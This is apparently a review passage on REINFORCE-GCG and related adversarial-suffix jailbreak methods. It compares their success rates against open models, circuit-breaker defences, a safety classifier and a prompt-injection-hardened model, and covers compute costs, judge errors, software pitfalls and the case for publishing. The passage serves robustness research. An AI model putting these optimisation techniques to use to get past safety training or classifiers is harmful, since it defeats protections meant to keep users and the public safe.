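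In the comparison by Geisler and colleagues, every variant that used the new objective at either stage also used it to choose which prompt from the run to submit. That choice depends heavily on whether the judge found the greedy response harmful, so part of the gain may come from checking real responses during the run and keeping a prompt that worked. Selection also mattered in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), which picked 100 suffixes from a long search for validation. Picking them purely by lowest loss often yielded near-duplicates. When half of them instead came from randomly chosen steps of the search, the success rate rose from about 78% to 86%.

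Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, improved the choice of candidates while keeping a fixed target and using no judge during the search. Xiao optimised one suffix for 20 requests and tested it on HarmBench's 200 standard requests. With both ordinary GCG and GJO, an attack that loosens the target, the success rate had largely stopped rising by about step 350, although the loss kept falling. Xiao's explanation is that choosing the candidate with the lowest current loss may leave little room for later improvement.

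TACS therefore gives extra weight to the first tokens of the target and estimates how much the next step could still gain from each candidate. It also penalises candidates that this score favours unusually strongly compared with a simpler score. On Llama 3 8B, TACS reached an ASR of 96.0%, against 61.5% for GJO and 20.5% for GCG. Removing the estimate of future gains alone lowered the ASR to 80.5%, and removing the penalty alone lowered it to 89.5%. Neither accounts for most of the improvement over GCG, so it is hard to tell where most of it comes from.

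These figures are not directly comparable to the 73% for REINFORCE-GCG, which searches for a separate suffix for each request, and Xiao did not test the REINFORCE objective. But they weaken the inference that ordinary GCG fails on Llama 3 mainly because its target is fixed. Even with a fixed target, some of the failure seems to come from how GCG chooses candidates.

### What each step costs

Ordinary GCG only has to compute the probability of a short target. The REINFORCE version also has to write responses, score them and compare candidates on several longer texts. Geisler and colleagues timed a step on Llama 3 with one H100 graphics processor:

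| Attack | Writing responses | Computing the gradient | Judging | Choosing a candidate | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG | none | 0.1 s | none | 1.2 s | 1.3 s |
| REINFORCE-GCG, short harmless responses | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 1.7 s | 2.6 s |
| REINFORCE-GCG, long harmful responses | 3.4 s | 0.3 s | 0.6 s | 8.9 s | 13.2 s |

A step therefore takes two to ten times as long, mostly because the 512 candidates are run on longer responses; the judge adds little time. Steps slow down mainly once the attack is succeeding, so stopping at the first good result, which Geisler and colleagues did not try, could save a lot of time.

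In a runtime experiment by Geisler and colleagues, a REINFORCE-GCG step took on average 9.4 times as long as an ordinary GCG step, and a REINFORCE-PGD step took 33.3 times as long as an ordinary PGD step. Generating responses adds proportionally more time to PGD because its ordinary steps are much shorter. In earlier tests on Vicuna, the same group measured 28.2 steps per second for PGD and 0.3 for GCG. PGD also gets only one new prompt per request from the responses, while GCG uses them to compare hundreds.

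A fairer test gives every attack the same amount of time. Geisler and colleagues ran ordinary GCG for 5,000 steps, ten times the usual number, on 50 requests. At 1.3 seconds a step, this takes about 1.8 hours per request, roughly as long as 500 of the slowest REINFORCE-GCG steps. The extra steps did not make up for GCG's fixed target. On Llama 3 8B, both REINFORCE attacks still had higher success rates than GCG over most of the time range, and on Gemma 1.1 2B, REINFORCE-PGD did particularly well.

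The test somewhat favours the new attacks because it scores them with the same judge they optimised against. It also uses GCG as the baseline, although ordinary PGD needs much less compute to optimise for a fixed target and could have taken about 33 steps in the time of one REINFORCE-PGD step.

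## What the experiments and later tests found

Geisler and colleagues ran both attacks against five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using HarmBench's 200 standard requests and grading one greedy response to each. They changed the objective of GCG and PGD but left the other settings almost unchanged and did not tune them to individual models.

| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, expected reward | PGD, fixed target | PGD, expected reward |
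|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new objective did better than the fixed target in all ten comparisons, by an average of 25 percentage points with GCG and 16 with PGD. The smallest gain, on Llama 2 with PGD, was ten requests out of 200, which could be due to chance, but the 38-point gain on Llama 3 with GCG is too large to be. On Vicuna, there was little room for improvement because the fixed target already worked on 86% of requests.

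The abstract's claim that the objective doubles the success rate on Llama 3 is true only of GCG. With PGD, the rate rose from 57% to 69%. Ordinary PGD had already beaten ordinary GCG by 22 points on this model, although both aimed at a fixed target. This may be partly because PGD could change 50 tokens, half of them before the request, while GCG could change only a 20-token suffix. GCG's poor baseline on Llama 3 was therefore partly due to its search rather than its target, which fits what Xiao later found with TACS.

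Geisler and colleagues also noticed that some successful responses open with a refusal and then give the answer. An attack that rewards only a compliant opening would not target these responses.

### Grading with the judge that the attack optimised

The same judge supplied the rewards for REINFORCE-GCG and graded its final results. The only difference was that the final grading covered up to 512 tokens of each response instead of 128. This changed the success rate little on most models, though it fell from 63% to 56% on Llama 2. Grading longer responses does not reveal mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

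The PGD runs are a better check, because the Mistral judge guided the search and the Llama 2 judge gave the final grade. When both judges graded the first 128 tokens of the responses to the new attack, the Mistral judge's success rates were on average 13 points higher. The gap was only 3 points for ordinary PGD, which had not optimised against either judge. So roughly ten points of the apparent success came from optimising against the Mistral judge specifically.

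On Llama 3, the Llama 2 judge scored the new objective below the old one at 128 tokens (48% to 55%) but above it at 512 tokens (69% to 57%). One possible explanation is that the Mistral judge counts a promising start as a success, while the Llama 2 judge requires harmful content that appears later. The gains in the main table therefore hold under a different judge, although both judges come from HarmBench and may share some errors.

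Geisler and colleagues published randomly chosen successful attacks for each model and saw no systematic problem with the judging, but some of the examples are weak. One request was for help using a piracy site without getting caught, and the part of Gemma's response that they printed advises the user to pick legal content and avoid copyrighted material.

Grading only the greedy response seems to matter less. In experiments with several attacks and other models, Beyer and colleagues measured average success rates of 16.4% for greedy responses and 14.1% for single random samples, a difference that was not statistically significant.

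### Circuit breakers and the rise from 2% to 50%

The best-known result in the paper concerns circuit breakers, a defence that Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Circuit breakers act on the model's internal states, whereas ordinary safety training mainly teaches a model to open with a refusal. During training, the developer pushes the states that accompany harmful text away from their original values, while keeping the states for harmless text close to theirs. If an attacker gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the answer should then break down into incoherent text, so a compliant opening alone helps the attacker very little.

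In the abstract, Geisler and colleagues report that their objective raised the success rate against a circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B from 2% to 50%. The full results, all with GCG, are more informative:

| Target or seed | Fixed-target objective | Expected-reward objective |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's target sentence | 2% | 23% |
| Opening chosen by AdvPrefix | 14% | 48% |
| Harmful response from an earlier attack | not reported | 50%, on a subset of requests |

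With the same target sentence in both attacks, the success rate rises from 2% to 23%. To reach 50%, Geisler and colleagues gave the attack a much better seed for each request, the most harmful response they had already obtained from the undefended Llama 3. They had such seeds only for requests on which the earlier attack had succeeded, so the 50%, unlike the 2%, excludes the other requests, which are probably harder. If the included requests are the 73% on which REINFORCE-GCG had succeeded against the undefended model, the success rate over all requests would be about 37%, plus whatever the attack would have added on the excluded ones.

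The AdvPrefix row is a cleaner comparison, since both attacks start from the same openings and neither figure is limited to the subset. A better opening alone raised the success rate from 2% to 14%, and the new objective alone raised it to 23%. Together they raised it to 48%, more than the sum of the separate gains. Apparently, a good opening gives the search a useful starting point, and the new objective lets it move on from there. However, Geisler and colleagues generated the openings for the undefended Llama 3, and openings fitted to the defended model might have helped the fixed-target attack more.

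The choice of target matters much more on the undefended model. GCG with AdvPrefix openings and the old objective reached a 70% attack success rate, almost as high as the new objective with the standard seed (73%). Using AdvPrefix openings with the new objective gave 81%. A developer who only wanted to test ordinary Llama 3 could get most of the benefit from a better target, without generating and judging responses at every step.

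Geisler and colleagues add that the circuit-breaker model often begins to stutter late in its responses. HarmBench's judge counts a clear attempt at the task as a success, so some of these successes may be of little use to an attacker. However, Schwinn and Geisler had found in 2024 that circuit breakers were less robust than first reported. Their attack altered the numerical vectors that represent the input tokens, which gives an attacker more freedom than text does. The REINFORCE result shows that an attack limited to real tokens can also exploit this kind of weakness.

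### A different judge and repeated sampling

Beyer and colleagues later tested REINFORCE-GCG under quite different conditions, though the test was not fully independent because Günnemann is an author of both papers. The team ran each version of GCG for 250 steps on the first 100 HarmBench requests. StrongREJECT, a judge designed to produce few false positives, scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. One of the four models was a "deeply aligned" Llama 2, trained to return to refusing even after a compliant opening.

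| Model | GCG, one response | REINFORCE-GCG, one response | GCG, best of 50 | REINFORCE-GCG, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 37% | 65% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Deeply aligned Llama 2 7B | 6% | 12% | 37% | 54% |

REINFORCE-GCG was ahead on every model, but against circuit breakers it led by only one request out of 100. The original experiment, with the same kind of seed, had found a lead of 23% to 2%. The later test used half as many steps and a stricter judge. The judge is probably the more important difference, given the stuttering.

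The results on the deeply aligned Llama 2 are the best evidence for the new objective. Geisler and colleagues had expected developers to adopt this kind of training. On this model, REINFORCE-GCG doubled the success rate with a single response and raised it by 17 percentage points with 50 responses.

These comparisons gave both attacks the same number of steps, but not the same amount of computation. Beyer and colleagues estimated that one step of REINFORCE-GCG takes as much computation as sampling 392 responses of 256 tokens, against 92 for an ordinary GCG step. REINFORCE-GCG therefore used more than four times as much computation. On Llama 3.1, where it led by three to five points, ordinary GCG might have caught up if given more computation.

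On Llama 3.1, sampling many responses to the plain request, with no suffix, worked nearly as well as REINFORCE-GCG and took far less computation. Sampling 1,000 responses takes about as much computation as two and a half steps of REINFORCE-GCG. It produced at least one response that StrongREJECT counted as harmful for 61% of requests, compared with 68% for 250 steps of REINFORCE-GCG followed by 50 samples. Plain sampling was much less effective on the deeply aligned Llama 2, where 1,000 samples succeeded on 9% of requests and REINFORCE-GCG on 54%. The success of AutoDAN, an attack that starts from handwritten jailbreaks, also varied widely by model. With 50 responses, it reached 96% on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, but no more than 8% on the two hardened models.

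Drawing many responses also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. Two people checked 400 responses that StrongREJECT had marked as successes, and agreed with it on 59% of those from single-response runs and 54% of the borderline cases from repeated sampling. After Beyer and colleagues corrected their success rates for false positives, REINFORCE-GCG still had a higher success rate than GCG on all four models with 50 responses. The corrections are rough, since the corrected single-response figures imply that the judge was right nearly 80% of the time, compared with 59% in the human check.

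### Fewer refusals, but no worse answers

Beyer and colleagues found that responses fall into roughly three groups: refusals, compliant answers that are incomplete or off topic, and harmful answers. As ordinary GCG runs, refusals become rarer, but on most models the share of harmful answers among the non-refusals hardly changes. This is expected, because GCG optimises only for a compliant opening.

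REINFORCE-GCG rewards harmful content directly, so it should have raised that share, but its curves looked much the same as GCG's. Beyer and colleagues first suspected a mismatch between the HarmBench judge that guided the search and the StrongREJECT judge that graded the results, but the pattern remained when they used StrongREJECT for both. They did not determine the cause. One possible cause is that the attack gives early tokens up to five times the weight of late ones, and the early tokens usually determine whether a model refuses.

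If REINFORCE-GCG leaves the proportion of useless answers unchanged, its higher success rates come mainly from getting past refusals more often. That is still useful in a robustness test, but it is a narrower achievement than optimising the harmfulness of the whole response.

### A less favourable comparison

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, which criticised AdvPrefix's fixed pool of openings, also includes a REINFORCE baseline, with an average success rate of 52.5% on 100 requests from AdvBench, an older collection of harmful requests, and 48.3% on HarmBench. The AdvBench rates by model were 27% for Llama 3, 54% for Vicuna, 64% for Qwen2.5 and 65% for Mistral. Ordinary GCG did worse on the last three but better on Llama 3, at 42%. The Llama 3 result is the reverse of the one Geisler and colleagues emphasised most. The paper's own attack averaged 98.8%.

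This result is weak evidence for several reasons. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* limits the baselines to 300 steps, and its appendix on the REINFORCE objective describes a variant built into the new attack, which keeps only the first 20 tokens of each response. If the baseline was this variant, it discarded most of the text that the original objective is meant to score. It is unclear whether the test used the original code at all.

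The scoring is a larger problem. GPT-4o rates each response between 0 and 1 on harmfulness $H$, relevance $R$, usefulness $U$, non-refusal $A$ and coherence $C$, and an attack succeeds if

$$0.4H+0.15\,(R+U+A+C)\ \geq\ 0.6$$

A completely harmless response can pass, because full marks on the other four criteria give it a score of exactly 0.6. The new attack also uses this scorer to choose its targets, so it has the advantage of optimising against its own grader, as REINFORCE-GCG did in the original experiments. The 98.8% and 52.5% figures therefore don't reliably measure the difference between the two methods.

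### How much depends on the software

A white-box attack searches over tokens, but an attacker who uses a hosted model can only submit text. The model's software splits that text into tokens, and the resulting tokens may differ from those the search found. For example, the last token of the request and the first token of the suffix may merge into one. Earlier implementations, including HarmBench's, check the suffix on its own, so they miss such merges.

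*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox from the Technical University of Munich that includes its own version of REINFORCE-GCG, checks the whole conversation at once. In 3,000 runs of ordinary GCG, this check rejected 2% more candidates than existing checks did, and 94% of the runs contained at least one candidate that existing checks had missed. Together with corrections to spaces and end-of-turn tokens, it raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% in a test on Llama 2 7B.

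If that figure means percentage points, the corrections help about as much as the new objective, which gained 24 points on Llama 2. Geisler and colleagues used HarmBench's implementation of GCG, so their baseline may be too low. Their own attack keeps most of GCG's procedure and probably has the same faults, so it is hard to tell whether fixing both would narrow the gap.

Even greedy responses depend on the software. When it processes several prompts of different lengths together, small numerical differences can change the most likely token and everything after it. For Llama 3.1 8B, responses generated this way matched those to the same prompts processed alone in only 19% of cases with standard software and 71% with *AdversariaLLM*. A success rate based on one greedy response per request is therefore less repeatable than it appears.

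### Fixed targets in 2026

Researchers have kept improving attacks with fixed targets. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on four models, using the same fixed-target loss and the same compute limit. Two refinements of GCG did best. Methods that reached a lower loss also tended to produce more harmful responses, with a rank correlation of 0.90. So the fixed-target loss can still be a good way to compare search methods, even though a lower loss on a particular model does not guarantee a harmful answer.

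They also changed one part of the attack at a time on Gemma 3 12B and measured how well the resulting suffixes worked on 100 other requests. Replacing the loss or adding terms to it brought no consistent gain. The loss changes they describe kept the usual target, so this result is not evidence against an objective that scores whole responses. Replacing the target sentence with a response from a jailbroken copy of the same model raised the median score by more than half. This agrees with the AdvPrefix results on undefended Llama 3, where a realistic target brought most of the improvement. The most effective change was a handwritten prompt template, but Ben-Tov and Sharif found that most of its success came from the template itself and not from the search.

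In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents improved the search by repeatedly writing and testing new variants, starting from more than 30 published methods. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, the best variant succeeded on 80% of unseen requests, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the agents' best method had a 100% success rate, compared with 82% for the strongest earlier method after automatic tuning.

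A fixed target suits both of these tasks because the attacker wants one particular output, either a verdict of "safe" or a specified word. The objection to the affirmative objective applies to open-ended requests, where a response can begin correctly and still fail. *Claudini* therefore leaves open which objective is better for ordinary jailbreaks, but it shows that search methods could still be improved considerably after the REINFORCE paper. A better search may still break a model that withstands one published attack, as happened with most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

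### The case for publishing the attack

Geisler and colleagues justify publication much as they did for PGD in 2024, arguing that the attack requires white-box access and is valuable to developers. They also cite the usual practice in computer security of revealing weaknesses so that developers can fix them in later versions.

The REINFORCE paper acknowledges that the risk is greatest for openly released models, which are the ones it attacked. A developer can train the next version to resist the attack but cannot repair or recall copies that people have already downloaded.

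Still, publishing the attack probably gave people with open-weight models little new power. They can already remove a model's refusals by further training, as the makers of "uncensored" models do, after which they need no adversarial suffix. Developers gain more from the attack because they need to know how a model behaves with its safety training intact.
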